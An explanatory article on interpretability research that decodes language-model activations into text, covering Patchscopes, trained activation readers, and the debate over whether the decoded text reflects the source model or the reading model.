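# Model dependence of text decoded from patched activations

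## How a patched activation is turned into text

A large language model is a neural network that continues a text one small piece at a time. Internally, it works on vectors called activations, which are lists of usually several thousand numbers. Nobody can tell what an activation means by looking at the numbers, so since 2024 several research groups have tried having a model describe it. They copy the activation from one run of a model into another run, and let the model in the second run write about it in ordinary language.

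Text decoded from a patched activation is often fluent and sometimes strikingly apt. It comes from two runs, possibly of two different models. It could reflect the model that supplied the activation, the model that wrote the text, or something that most language models have in common. Model dependence is the degree to which the text would change if one of the models changed, and judging it requires knowing how the text is produced.

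### Layers, positions and the residual stream

A model first splits its input into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. It converts each token into a vector and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer produces an updated vector for each token, called an activation or hidden state, which is identified by its layer and token position. The model used in the introductory article *Can Large Language Models Explain Their Internal Mechanisms?* (Hussein, Ghandeharioun and colleagues, 2024) has 40 layers, so it computes 320 activations for an eight-token prompt.

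Nearly all current language models are transformers. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on model internals, write one transformer layer as two additions:

$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

Here $h_{\ell-1}$ stands for the vectors from the layer below, one per position. The attention module, $\mathrm{Attn}_\ell$, moves information between positions, and each position can draw only on itself and earlier positions. The multi-layer perceptron, $\mathrm{MLP}_\ell$, is a small network that works on each position separately. The equations leave out a rescaling step called layer normalisation. Each module adds its output to the position's existing vector. This running sum is called the residual stream, and at layer $\ell$ it equals the token's initial vector plus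 the outputs of all the modules so far. After the last layer, the model multiplies the final position's vector by the unembedding matrix to get a score for each token in the vocabulary. It then picks a token, appends it to the text and repeats the process.

Because each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, the last token of a name is the first position where the model can combine the whole name. In "Diana, Princess of Wales", the activation at "Diana" is computed without access to "Wales".

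The coordinates of the residual stream also have no fixed meaning. Barez and colleagues explain that no operation in the residual stream singles out individual axes, so rotating the whole space and adjusting the weights to match would leave the computation unchanged. Two models could therefore represent the same information with very different vectors, and copying a vector directly from one to the other would then produce nonsense.

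### From patching to a Patchscope

Activation patching means running a model on one prompt, saving an activation, and then running the model on another prompt while overwriting one activation with the saved one. The rest of the second run continues from the altered value. Researchers have mostly used this to find where a model stores particular information. For example, if a model asked which country Tokyo is in answers "France" after receiving an activation from a prompt about Paris, then that layer and position carried information that affects the answer.

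Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues (2024), in *Patchscopes*, put the operation to a different use. They write the second prompt in such a way that a natural continuation of it will put the content of the copied activation into words, and they call a set-up of this kind a Patchscope. Four things identify the activation under study: a source prompt $S$, a token position $i$, a source model $M$ and a layer $\ell$. The activation itself is $h_i^\ell$. Reading it takes five further choices:

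- a target prompt $T$, which the second run receives as its input;
- a target position $i^*$ in that prompt, usually a placeholder such as "x" or "?";
- a map $f$, which converts the activation into a vector that fits the second model (the identity, which changes nothing, will do if both runs use the same model);
- a reading model $M^*$, which writes the text;
- a target layer $\ell^*$, at which the activation goes in.

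The term "target model" can be confusing because Ghandeharioun and colleagues use it for the reading model, while later papers use it for the source model.

The procedure is then to run $M$ on $S$ and save $h_i^\ell$, apply $f$, run $M^*$ on $T$ up to layer $\ell^*$, and make the replacement

$$\bar h_{i^*}^{\ell^*} \leftarrow f(h_i^\ell)$$

where the bar marks an activation of the second run. The remaining layers of $M^*$ carry on from there, and the model generates text as usual.

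The content of the text depends on the target prompt. To learn which token an activation stands for, Ghandeharioun and colleagues use a string of repetitions ("cat → cat; 135 → 135; hello → hello; ?"), which prompts the model to repeat whatever is at the question mark. To extract a fact about a country, they patch the country's activation into the "x" of "The largest city in x" and look for the city's name in the output.

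Some older tools are very simple Patchscopes. The logit lens multiplies a middle-layer activation by the unembedding matrix to see which token the model would predict if it stopped there. In Patchscopes terms, this is a patch into the last layer of the same model. No attention or MLP follows the patch, so the target prompt has no influence on the result. Other Patchscopes can produce whole sentences because more of the network runs after the patch, but this also makes their output hard to interpret.

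### Diana, Princess of Wales

Ghandeharioun and colleagues illustrate the method with the source prompt "Diana, Princess of Wales". The source position is the last token of the name. Vicuna 13B, a chat model with 13 billion parameters, is both the source model and the reading model. The target prompt lists a few names, each with a short description, and ends with the placeholder "x". They patch the activation from each layer into the same layer of the second run, one layer at a time, and each time the model completes the pattern by describing "x".

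| Layer | Text that Vicuna 13B wrote |
|---|---|
| 1–2 | Country in the United Kingdom |
| 3 | Country in Europe |
| 4 | Title held by female sovereigns in their own right or by queens consort |
| 5 | Title given to the wife of the Prince of Wales (and later King) |
| 6 | Diana, Princess of Wales (1961-1997), the first wife of Prince Charles … |

Up to layer 3, the descriptions fit the word "Wales" alone. At layers 4 and 5 they seem to include "Princess of" as well, and at layer 6 they fit the whole name. We would expect this if attention gathers the earlier tokens into the last one, a little more at each layer. The progression is less direct for "Alexander the Great" in the same model, where the text describes Great Britain and the Great Depression before it describes the king.

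The text for layer 6 contains the years 1961 and 1997 and the name of Prince Charles, none of which appear in the source prompt. Two explanations would produce the same output. The source run may have already retrieved those facts by its sixth layer. Or the activation may have held little more than the identity of one particular person, and the later layers of the second run, whose weights store the same facts about her, supplied the rest.

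Ghandeharioun and colleagues note that computation after the patch can add information, so the method does not guarantee that the activation held everything that appears in the text. Only the activation carries information from the source prompt into the second run, because that run never receives the prompt itself. A successful Patchscope shows that the information can be decoded from the activation with the help of the layers that follow the patch.

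This is a fairly minor concern when Vicuna is both the source model and the decoding model, because anything the later layers add is at least something Vicuna has learned. If a different model decoded the activation, the dates might be facts that the source model never learned.

The target layer determines how much computation remains. In Hussein and colleagues' Diana example, every activation goes into the first layer, so almost the whole network can add detail to it. A later target layer leaves less of the network to do this but causes another problem. If the activation goes in at layer 10, the layers below 10 still hold ordinary activations for the letter "x", and every token the model generates afterwards can attend to those. Ghandeharioun and colleagues call this placeholder contamination and suspect it is why their descriptions match Wikipedia increasingly well over roughly the first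 five layers and then slowly get worse.

A Patchscope can also lose information. Barez and colleagues point out that an ordinary language model has not been trained to decode vectors spliced into its prompt, and the splice can push its internal state outside its normal range. The output then degrades and may leave out parts of the activation's content. So if the text omits something, that is weak evidence that the activation lacked it.

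### Readers trained for the task

Latent Interpretation Tuning (LIT), which Pan and colleagues introduced in 2024, uses supervised learning to train a model to read activations. As Barez and colleagues describe it, each training example consists of an activation, a question about it and the right answer. To make one, the researchers give the source model a prompt meant to plant some attribute, such as an instruction to show triumphant hubris in the next reply, and save an activation. For this example, the question is how the assistant replies, and the answer is that its replies convey self-assured victory. The researchers then fine-tune the reading model to give such answers when it receives the activation and the question.

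An off-the-shelf commercial model writes both the prompts and the question-answer pairs, so the answer treated as correct is a third model's description of the prompt. The training procedure does not test the assumption that the activation contains what the answer mentions.

*Activation Oracles* (Karvonen, Chua and colleagues, 2025) extends the approach to readers meant to answer any question about any activation. The training mixture of about a million examples has three parts: the LIT data, seven classification tasks recast as yes-or-no questions (such as whether a review is positive), and a task in which the reader receives activations from a stretch of text and has to produce the tokens just before or just after it. This last task needs no labels, so it can use any text.

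The prompt to an oracle names the layer the activations came from, then has one placeholder (a question mark) per activation, then the question. After the oracle's second layer, the researchers change the activation at each placeholder as follows:

$$h_{\text{new}} = h + \frac{\lVert h \rVert}{\lVert v \rVert}\, v$$

Here $h$ is the placeholder's activation, $v$ is the vector from the source model, and the double bars denote a vector's length. Dividing $v$ by its length leaves only its direction, and multiplying by the length of $h$ makes it as long as $h$. If $h$ has length 10 and $v$ has length 200, the oracle receives $v$ shrunk to length 10 and added to $h$. This rescaling gives vectors from different layers, or differences between two activations, a comparable size, but it removes any information the length of $v$ might have encoded.

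LIT overwrites the placeholder's activation, as a Patchscope does. Karvonen and colleagues instead add the vector to that activation, because they found that overwriting made activations grow excessively during training. They describe a Patchscope as an untrained oracle, one that still has the source model's original weights. The caveat about later computation applies to their trained oracle too, if anything more strongly, because in their evaluations the vector comes from halfway through the source model and enters the oracle at an early layer, so nearly all of the oracle's layers process it before any text appears. They also did not train the oracle to express uncertainty, so it will often give an answer even when it has little information to base one on.

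Natural language autoencoders turn activations into text without using questions and answers. Anthropic describes its own method in *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026). The method starts with three copies of one model. The source model stays frozen and supplies activations. The activation verbalizer receives one activation and writes a description of it. The activation reconstructor receives only the description and tries to reproduce the activation. Anthropic trains the verbalizer and the reconstructor together, by reinforcement learning, to increase the similarity between the reconstructed activation and the original. The idea is that if an activation can be rebuilt from a description, the description must have captured what was in it.

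This method doesn't use a third model to supply the answers, which removes one of LIT's assumptions. But the score measures only whether the vector can be recovered from the description, and Anthropic reports descriptions with clearly false details, such as a phrase about a white jacket that was not in the original text. All three copies also start from the same weights, so a description can score well without being useful to any other model.

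### Where the model can make a difference

The process starts with the source model, whose weights and input determine what the activation contains. If the model never learned who Diana was, its residual stream can't contain that information at any layer, so no reader model can recover it from there.

If the reading model is a different one, a map usually comes next. Ghandeharioun and colleagues fit theirs by linear regression, much as earlier work did between layers of a single model. One collects pairs of activations, $h_s$ from the source model and $h^*_s$ from the reading model, for many examples $s$, and looks for the matrix $A$ and the constant vector $b$ that minimise

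$$\sum_s \|A h_s + b - h^*_s\|^2$$

A map of this kind is biased toward the reading model's average activation. If some part of that model's activation cannot be predicted linearly from the source activation, the regression can at best predict the average for that part. The reading model then receives a vector typical of its own activations there, and could produce plausible text from it.

The reading model's knowledge affects the decoded text, as the Diana example showed, and so do the tendencies it learned in training. An oracle trained on a million answers has learned which ones are common.

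The target prompt also affects the decoded text. The first demonstration in Hussein and colleagues' prompt is "Syria: Country in the Middle East". The phrase "Country in Europe" in the table above follows the same pattern, so its form comes partly from the prompt even if its content came from the activation. Prompt effects can also hide information. When Karvonen and colleagues asked untrained models yes-or-no questions about activations, the models scored near chance. The researchers attributed this more to the models' sensitivity to prompt format than to any basic inability.

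The layer an activation is taken from determines how much processing the source model has done, and the layer it is injected into determines how much the reading model has left to do. Moving the injection up by one layer improved one of the activation oracles' results by 11%. The scoring rule can also make results depend on the model. In their test of factual attributes, Ghandeharioun and colleagues counted a Patchscope as correct if the right answer appeared within 20 tokens for at least one target layer. This rule is reasonable for testing whether a fact can be decoded at all, but in a comparison of two models it favours the deeper one, which has more layers to try.

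### Architecture and everything else

People often attribute differences between two models' results to architecture, usually without enough evidence. Architecture is the form of the computation, including the number of layers, the length of the vectors, and the variants of attention and MLP the layers use. For example, Barez and colleagues note that Llama 3 uses grouped-query attention and a gated MLP called SwiGLU, while DeepSeek-V3 uses multi-head latent attention and a mixture of experts. The weights are the numbers learned in training. Two models with the same architecture, trained from different random starting points, will have different weights and quite possibly residual streams in different coordinates.

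Training data and post-training, the later stage that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant, both shape the weights. Vicuna is LLaMA after further fine-tuning on instruction data, so architecture could not explain any difference between their results under the same procedure. The tokenizer, which splits text into tokens, differs between model families, so a rule such as "take the activation at the last token of the name" can select a whole word in one family and a fragment in another. Hussein and colleagues show with the word "Dubai" that the decoded text changes from layer to layer as the model takes in more of a word's fragments.

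Llama and Qwen models come from different companies, Meta and Alibaba, and differ in training data, tokenizer, post-training and weights, as well as in any parts of their design they don't share. If a Patchscope works on one and fails on the other, any of these differences could be the cause, or the researcher may have picked a layer that suits one model better. Barez and colleagues note that representations can diverge because of architecture, data or the course of training, and a comparison between two families changes all three at once. Attributing the failure to architecture would require a pair of models that differ in little else, and some idea of how much two training runs of the same architecture differ.

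### Three meanings of transfer

The claim that a decoding result "transfers" to another model can mean three quite different things.

Decoding can work across models in the sense that the same procedure succeeds on each one. Ghandeharioun and colleagues ran their repetition prompt on four models (LLaMA2, Vicuna, GPT-J and Pythia), and Karvonen and colleagues trained separate oracles for Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Claude models. In these experiments, each reader model decodes activations from the model it was built from or from a fine-tuned variant of that model. Success therefore shows that the procedure is general, but it does not show whether the models represent anything in the same way.

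One model can also decode another's activations. Ghandeharioun and colleagues used the 13-billion-parameter Vicuna to decode activations from the 7-billion-parameter version, with a fitted map between them. They stayed within model families and left patching between families as an open problem. Activation oracles are a borderline case. Each is trained on the activations of one model and then decodes those of its fine-tuned variants without further training. The oracle and the variant have different weights but the same architecture and starting point, and the oracle works without a map.

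The remaining sense concerns whether a causal finding about one model also holds in another, and it needs no decoded text. Suppose a researcher finds a direction in one model's residual stream that makes the model refuse requests when she adds it to the activations. She converts the direction with a map, adds the result to a second model's activations, and checks whether that model refuses too. The constant $b$ doesn't affect the converted direction, because a direction is a difference between two activations and the constant cancels in the subtraction.

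Success in one sense does not guarantee success in the others. A procedure may work on two models even if neither can decode the other's activations. A reading model may also produce correct text from another model's activation even though a direction mapped from the same source model has no effect on the reading model's behaviour. Correct text shows that the reading model can extract the information when prompted for it, but the direction has an effect only if the model's later layers respond to it during normal processing.

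## Three views of what the decoded text shows

Researchers give three broad accounts of where the content of decoded text comes from. On the shared-representation view, capable models represent the world in much the same way, so the text should be similar whichever model supplied the activation. On the source-model view, the text reflects the particular model that produced the activation, and that model is best able to read its own activations. On the reading-model view, the activation mostly carries information about the input, and the reading model uses what it learned in training to infer a plausible answer.

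### Representations that models share

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that neural networks are converging on a single statistical model of reality, even when their training data and objectives differ. The name refers to Plato's cave, whose prisoners know the world only from shadows on a wall. In this analogy, photographs and sentences are the shadows, and the networks recover something about the world that cast them.

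The hypothesis concerns the relations between a network's vectors. If $f(x)$ is the vector a network assigns to input $x$, its kernel is

$$K(x_i, x_j) = \langle f(x_i), f(x_j)\rangle$$

which measures how similar the network's vectors for two inputs are. Two networks can have the same kernel even if their vectors have different numbers of coordinates. To compare two kernels, Huh and colleagues find each input's $k$ nearest neighbours in both networks and compute the overlap. If four of a caption's ten nearest neighbours are the same in both, that caption scores 0.4, and the average over all inputs is the alignment score.

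Among 78 vision models, those that did well on more tasks were also more alike. Language models that predicted text better also aligned better with vision models. Earlier researchers had "stitched" pairs of networks by joining the lower layers of one to the upper layers of the other with a learned linear layer, and some of the combined networks worked well. A Patchscope with a map between two models closely resembles stitching, but it usually replaces one activation rather than a whole layer.

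Huh and colleagues argue that networks should converge for three reasons. First, each additional task rules out some representations, so a model that has to do many things has fewer to choose from. Second, a larger model can represent more functions, which makes it more likely to reach the best solution if there is one. Third, deep networks are biased toward simple solutions, and more strongly so as they grow, which makes a very large model less likely to use its spare capacity for something needlessly complicated and unique to itself.

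They also work out an idealised case. Suppose a network learns to distinguish pairs of observations that occur close together from pairs drawn at random. With enough data and capacity, its kernel becomes

$$\langle f(x_a), f(x_b)\rangle = \log\frac{P(x_a,x_b)}{P(x_a)\,P(x_b)} + c$$

where the fraction says how much more often the two observations occur together than they would by chance. If every event in the world corresponds to exactly one image and exactly one sentence, these probabilities are the same for images and for text, so both networks end up with the same kernel up to a constant. Real captions leave things out, and Huh and colleagues acknowledge that the proof doesn't cover them.

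If the hypothesis is right, a simple function should convert one model's activations into another's, and it should matter little which model is used to decode them. But the measured alignment between language and vision models reached only 0.16 out of a possible 1, and Huh and colleagues leave open whether the gap is noise or a real difference.

Later work has mostly narrowed the claim. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) shows that model size alone can inflate similarity scores. For measures that compare all the vectors at once, such as centred kernel alignment (CKA), the score of two unrelated networks grows roughly with the width of the vectors divided by the number of inputs. Depth has a similar effect, because researchers often compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match. Two 32-layer models have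 1,024 pairs of layers and two 80-layer models have 6,400, so the deeper models are more likely to get a high score by chance.

To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues shuffle one model's inputs so that the pairs no longer correspond, repeat the comparison many times, and count only the similarity that exceeds what shuffled data typically give. Most of the trend in the global measures then disappears. The models' representations still match in which inputs are neighbours, but not in the distances between them.

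Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, object that the original test used only 1,024 image-caption pairs. In a set that small, two models may pick the same neighbour because nothing closer is available. When they enlarged the set to 15 million, the overlap among ten neighbours fell from 0.135 to 0.008. They conclude that image and text models share broad categories but organise the details differently. This is less of a problem for patching between language models, because agreement between models of the same modality held up as the set grew.

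*Convergence Without Understanding* (2026), a study of language models from 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, is harder to reconcile with the shared-representation view. It found similarity mainly in the layers that process the input, before the model selects an answer. Randomly initialised models had a CKA of 0.864, against 0.612 for trained ones, which suggests that much of the similarity comes from the transformer design rather than learning. Width can inflate CKA, so the exact figures should be read with some caution. Still, a reader that worked across models might rely on little more than a common way of processing text.

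Some of the disagreement is about what should count as convergence. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, argue that the published results conflict partly because neighbourhoods, spanning trees and distances are different criteria, and two models can meet one without meeting another. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) treats the evidence for convergence as overwhelming but finds no consensus on what models converge to. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) raises the philosophical objection that similar internal structure does not by itself show that two models represent the same thing. This matters for decoded text, which makes claims about content ("this activation is about Diana") that a similarity score can't confirm.

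### Concepts patched between languages

Patching inside a single model gives the shared-representation view a different kind of support. In *Separating Tongue from Thought*, Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2024) asked whether Llama 2 7B has one concept of a book or a separate one for each language. They ran the model on a prompt that translates "book" from German to Italian, and patched the last token's activation into a prompt that translates "lemon" from French to Chinese.

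Patching at layers 0 to 11 changed little, and the most likely output was still the Chinese word for lemon. At layers 12 to 16 it was the Italian word for lemon, and at later layers the Italian word for book. The output language apparently enters the activation at the patched position before the concept does, so patching can change the language without changing the concept.

This result leaves open whether the concept itself is tied to a language. Dumas and colleagues therefore averaged activations for the same concept over prompts in several languages. If an activation is the sum of a concept part $z_C$ and a language part $z_{\ell_i}$, then averaging $k$ of them gives

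$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}(z_C + z_{\ell_i}) = z_C + \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} z_{\ell_i}$$

and the concept comes through intact. If each language had its own version of the concept, the average would be a muddle. In fact the averaged activation made the correct Chinese word more likely than an activation from a single prompt did. Averaging over different prompts in the same pair of languages brought no such gain. The model could also write a dictionary-style definition from an averaged activation, about as good as the one it wrote when prompted with the word itself.

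So a concept can be largely independent of language inside one model, at least for simple concepts, the only kind Dumas and colleagues tested. This doesn't show that two models share the concept. French and Chinese prompts pass through the same weights and produce vectors in the same coordinates, so the patch needs no map between them. Dumas and colleagues found the same benefit from averaging in Mistral, Llama 3, Qwen 1.5 and other models, but always patched a model's activations back into the same model. Qwen's vector for "book" could work for every language Qwen handles and still decode to nothing meaningful in Llama.

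### A model's own coordinates

The source-model view starts from a fact that the previous section explained: the coordinates of the residual stream have no fixed meaning. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, make the point precise for the last step of a language model, where

$$p(y\mid x) = \frac{\exp\big(f(x)^\top g(y)\big)}{\sum_{y'}\exp\big(f(x)^\top g(y')\big)}$$

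Here $f(x)$ is the final activation and $g(y)$ is token $y$'s vector in the unembedding matrix. For any invertible matrix $A$, replacing $f$ with $Af$ and $g$ with $A^{-\top}g$ leaves their dot product unchanged, so every probability stays the same although the activations may look completely different.

Nielsen and colleagues also give the converse. If two models have exactly the same output probabilities, and their vectors spread over all the available dimensions, then their final activations differ only by such a matrix. This supports fitting a linear map between models, but exact agreement is the most favourable case, and even then one model can't decode the other's vectors without the matrix. Real models disagree in their outputs, and the theorem doesn't cover their middle layers, where most patched activations come from.

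This problem doesn't arise for a model's own later layers, because training fitted them to the vectors that the earlier layers produce. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Belinda Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) base their Privileged Access Hypothesis on this advantage. The hypothesis is that a model trained to explain its own internals can do so more accurately than other models trained for the same job. If another model's activations have a different width, the researchers have to train a projection before that model can receive the vector. They also find that more similar models explain each other better, in tests that a later section describes. Researchers who move tools between models face the same obstacle, and Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific*, fit a map for every pair of models.

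However, a model reading its own activations shares the source model's knowledge as well as its coordinates, so it could answer correctly from its own weights even if the activation contained very little. Belinda Li and colleagues reduce this problem by asking about the model's internals, such as which inputs activate a particular direction. General knowledge about the world helps much less with these questions than with a question about Diana.

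### The input and the reading model

*Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Millicent Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2026) argues for the reading-model view with a prompt about someone called Alice. A researcher patches an activation from the prompt into a reading model and asks which country Alice comes from. As with Diana's dates, the source model may have added the answer to the activation, or the reading model may have supplied it after recovering only the name. If both models have learned the same facts, the answer will be the same either way.

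They call information privileged if one can get it by inspecting a model's internal states but not from its inputs and outputs. The country would count as privileged only if the source model supplied it. Otherwise the researcher could have skipped the patching and asked the reading model about the original prompt.

This account needs few assumptions. A source model has to keep much of its input in its activations to continue the text, and Millicent Li and colleagues show that a trained model can often reconstruct enough of the input from them to answer questions. The reading model is a large language model that can answer many questions from a name alone, so it would produce a lot of correct and fluent text even if the source model had added nothing. A correct answer is therefore poor evidence that activations contain privileged information when the reading model could have answered anyway,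 though the argument doesn't rule out that they do.

### What each view predicts

The three views are largely compatible. *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) notes, citing earlier work, that networks can differ in their absolute coordinates while the distances between their vectors stay consistent. In that case, a model would need a map to read another's activations, and the map would work because the two models share those distances. The reading model could still add details. In the Diana example, the source model may have identified the person the prompt names, placed her near other royals as most models would, and encoded all this in its own coordinates, while the reading model added the dates.

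The views predict different results when one part of the procedure changes. The table assumes the same source prompt throughout and, where the models differ, either a good map or a reader trained for the new pair.

| View | Only the source model changes | Only the reading model changes | The reading model receives the input text and no activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared representations | Text stays much the same | Text stays much the same | Text stays much the same, because the reading model forms a similar representation itself |
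| The particular source model | Text changes where the source models differ | Text becomes less accurate as the reading model becomes less like the source model | Text loses whatever was specific to the source model |
| The input and the reading model | Text stays much the same if the activation still conveys the input | Text changes where the reading models' knowledge differs | Text stays much the same |

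Withholding the activation is a good test of the source-model view but can't distinguish between the other two. That requires changing the reading model and asking about something on which the two reading models differ. Diana is a poor choice, since nearly every large model knows about her. The next section describes a test that Millicent Li and colleagues built around deliberate differences in knowledge. If the text gets worse when a new model does the reading, the cause may simply be a bad map.

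### Why the same text is weak evidence

Suppose activations from two source models, each decoded by its own reading model, both yield the text "the first wife of Prince Charles". The shared-representation view would explain the match, but so could the prompt and the reading models' training data. Both activations came from a prompt that named Diana, and both reading models probably learned about her from many of the same web pages, so each could have recovered her name and then written the phrase. If one reading model decoded both activations, the match is even weaker evidence for the view, because that model may tend to describe Diana this way.

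Language models often make the same mistakes without any patching, so a shared mistake is weaker evidence than the many ways to be wrong would suggest. If a question has three wrong options, two models choosing among them at random would agree a third of the time. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports far higher rates for some pairs. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X V3, which have no publicly stated connection, gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong in one collection of benchmarks. More accurate models also tended to agree more often when they were wrong. On a newer benchmark, *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

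Two models can have nearly the same outputs but very different representations. Nielsen and colleagues prove this by constructing two models whose most likely tokens match on every input but whose activations are arranged differently. Lengthening the unembedding vectors brings the probability of the most likely token close to 1 in both models, so their output probabilities become almost identical. The activations remain arranged differently, and no linear map converts one arrangement into the other.

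The same study found substantial differences between the representations of some trained image classifiers that performed similarly well, so the problem also occurs in practice. In its experiments on synthetic data, though, wider networks had more similar representations, and large language models may be closer to that case. The decoded text alone can't show which case applies. Agreement between two decoded texts is more informative when both contain the same unusual detail and neither reading model produces that detail from the input text alone.

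## Whether the text reports the source model's knowledge or the reading model's

Millicent Li and colleagues first tested the reading model without the activation. They gave it the source model's input as ordinary text, asked the question they would have asked about the activation, and compared its score with those of a LIT reader and a Patchscope. They did this with Llama 3.1 8B and again with Mistral's Ministral 8B. In each comparison, the source and reading models were built from the same model.

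### Answering without the activation

The six factual tasks come from earlier work on decoding. In one, the source model reads a fragment such as "the reverse of the New Zealand fifty-cent coin", and the reading model has to continue "The official currency of x". The fragment identifies the country, but one of the models has to supply the currency. Li and colleagues kept the earlier rule that the right word must appear within 20 tokens. LIT received the activations of every token in the fragment, while the Patchscope received only those of the last token. Both methods' scores are averages over layers 1 to 15 of the source model.

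| Task | Llama, input only | Llama, LIT | Llama, Patchscope | Ministral, input only | Ministral, LIT | Ministral, Patchscope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Currency of a country | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.31 | 0.85 | 0.77 | 0.14 |
| Country a food comes from | 0.58 | 0.45 | 0.21 | 0.45 | 0.48 | 0.01 |
| Athlete's position | 0.59 | 0.66 | 0.41 | 0.57 | 0.59 | 0.22 |
| Athlete's sport | 0.76 | 0.84 | 0.73 | 0.83 | 0.78 | 0.61 |
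| Company behind a product | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.32 | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.47 |
| Constellation of a star | 0.43 | 0.41 | 0.28 | 0.67 | 0.39 | 0.15 |
| Average | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.38 | 0.68 | 0.61 | 0.27 |

On average, LIT matched the input-only baseline with Llama and fell short of it with Ministral, while the Patchscope scored well below it with both. LIT beat Llama's baseline by a statistically significant margin on the two tasks about athletes. Some of that advantage may come from style, since LIT was trained to answer briefly, while an ordinary chat model can use up its 20 tokens before it answers. The Patchscope scores are rather unstable. When the researchers repeated the Llama runs one after another instead of in parallel on several processors, their average rose from 0.38 to 0.49.

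The tie shows that the activations gave the researchers nothing they couldn't have learned by prompting Llama, so these tasks don't require privileged information by Li and colleagues' definition. The source model may still have contributed to the answers. When Llama reads the fragment as text, its own layers compute the same activations that a patch would have delivered, and its weights hold the same facts. We therefore can't tell from these tasks which run supplied the word "dollar".

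### Rebuilding the input from the activations

A reading model can answer from the input only if the activations still convey it. To test whether they do, Li and colleagues trained separate models, called inverters, to reproduce a text from its layer 15 activations. They used 8.8 million training passages from MS MARCO, a public collection of web text.

Given the activations of every token, a Llama inverter rebuilt the test fragments almost word for word. It scored 95 out of 100 on BLEU, a measure of how many short word sequences two texts share. Given only a single activation, Llama scored 6 and T5-Base, an older and far smaller model, scored 13. Their reconstructions tended to keep the structure of the text but not the names. For example, "after moving into Pizza Hut Park in 2005" became "after moving to the Emirates Stadium in 2005".

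The researchers then gave the reconstructed text and the question to an ordinary Llama that received no activations. With reconstructions from all the activations, Llama averaged 0.64 over the six tasks, the same as LIT. With T5's reconstructions from a single activation, it averaged about 0.3. The Patchscope averaged 0.38, but that score counts a hit at any target layer. With one source layer and one target layer, the Patchscope averaged only about 0.1, and Llama with T5's reconstructions beat it on five of the six tasks.

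A reconstruction with the wrong names can still lead to the right answer. Pizza Hut Park and the Emirates Stadium are both football grounds, so confusing them would not stop a model from identifying the sport, though it would matter if the question were about the team.

None of this shows that a LIT reader reconstructs the input before answering. The inverters were trained separately, and the reader may do something quite different. Li and colleagues also allow that a reconstruction could contain some of the source model's knowledge as well as the input text, though they think this unlikely because the training rewarded exact copying. Still, if a model given only a reconstruction does as well as LIT, LIT's score on these tasks is no evidence that LIT extracted anything from the activations beyond the input.

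### People who do not exist

Li and colleagues built PersonaQA, a collection of texts about 72 imaginary people, to give the two models different knowledge. Each person has a country of origin and a favourite food, drink, music genre, sport and board game. Two commercial models wrote 250 biographies and 250 interviews for each person. The researchers fine-tuned the source model, but not the reading model, on these texts. They then prompted the source model with "My name is" and one of the names, and had the reading model complete phrases such as "The country of origin for x".

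PersonaQA has three versions. In the plausible version, the attributes fit the name, so Mohammad Aziz comes from Pakistan, likes biryani and follows cricket. The shuffled version keeps the names but redistributes the attributes, so Mohammad Aziz comes from France and prefers skiing. In the invented version, both are made up. Gravos Brixuna, for instance, comes from Veloria, and his sport is Zephyrball.

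A reading model that recovers only the name can do well on the plausible version by guessing from the name. The name doesn't help on the shuffled version, and the reading model has never seen the answers in the invented version. The results for Llama were as follows:

| Version | Country: input only | Country: LIT | Country: Patchscope | All six: input only | All six: LIT | All six: Patchscope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
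| Plausible | 0.36 | 0.72 | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.33 | 0.23 |
| Shuffled | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.12 |
| Invented | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

LIT's score for countries fell from 0.72 to 0.03 and then to zero. But the source model had learned something about the invented people. When completing sentences such as "x is from", it got 86% of the countries right and between 50% and 92% of the other attributes.

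In the most telling test, Li and colleagues took activations from the model that had learned the shuffled facts and compared LIT's answers with the original, plausible attributes. For countries, LIT scored 0.94 on the plausible attributes and 0.03 on the shuffled ones. The reading model therefore nearly always gave Pakistan as Mohammad Aziz's country, although the source model had learned that he came from France. When LIT read a source model that had learned the plausible facts, it scored only 0.72. If the answers came from the source model, it would be very strange for LIT to give the plausible country less often when the source model had learned it.

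The results for Ministral show that beating the input-only baseline doesn't prove that the activations conveyed much. LIT got every country right on the plausible version, while the baseline scored 0.03 because Ministral mostly refused to answer or ran past the 20-token limit. But LIT scored 0.01 on the shuffled version, so its advantage had come from answering in the expected form.

The wording of the question can also make the text less faithful to the activation. One test on the six factual tasks added a wrong suggestion to the question. Given an activation from the New Zealand fragment and a question asserting that the currency must be the shekel, LIT agreed. When the question suggested the forint more tentatively, LIT answered correctly. Even without any suggestion, a slight rewording lowered one task's score by as much as 60%.

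The argument from PersonaQA has a gap, though, because the activations may never have contained the facts. The prompt "My name is Mohammad Aziz" contains no question about his country, and a model could have the answer in its weights without retrieving it in the first half of its layers. If so, no reader could have found it there, and a score of zero on the invented version would reflect the prompt and the layers much more than the reader.

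### When the reading model learns the invented facts

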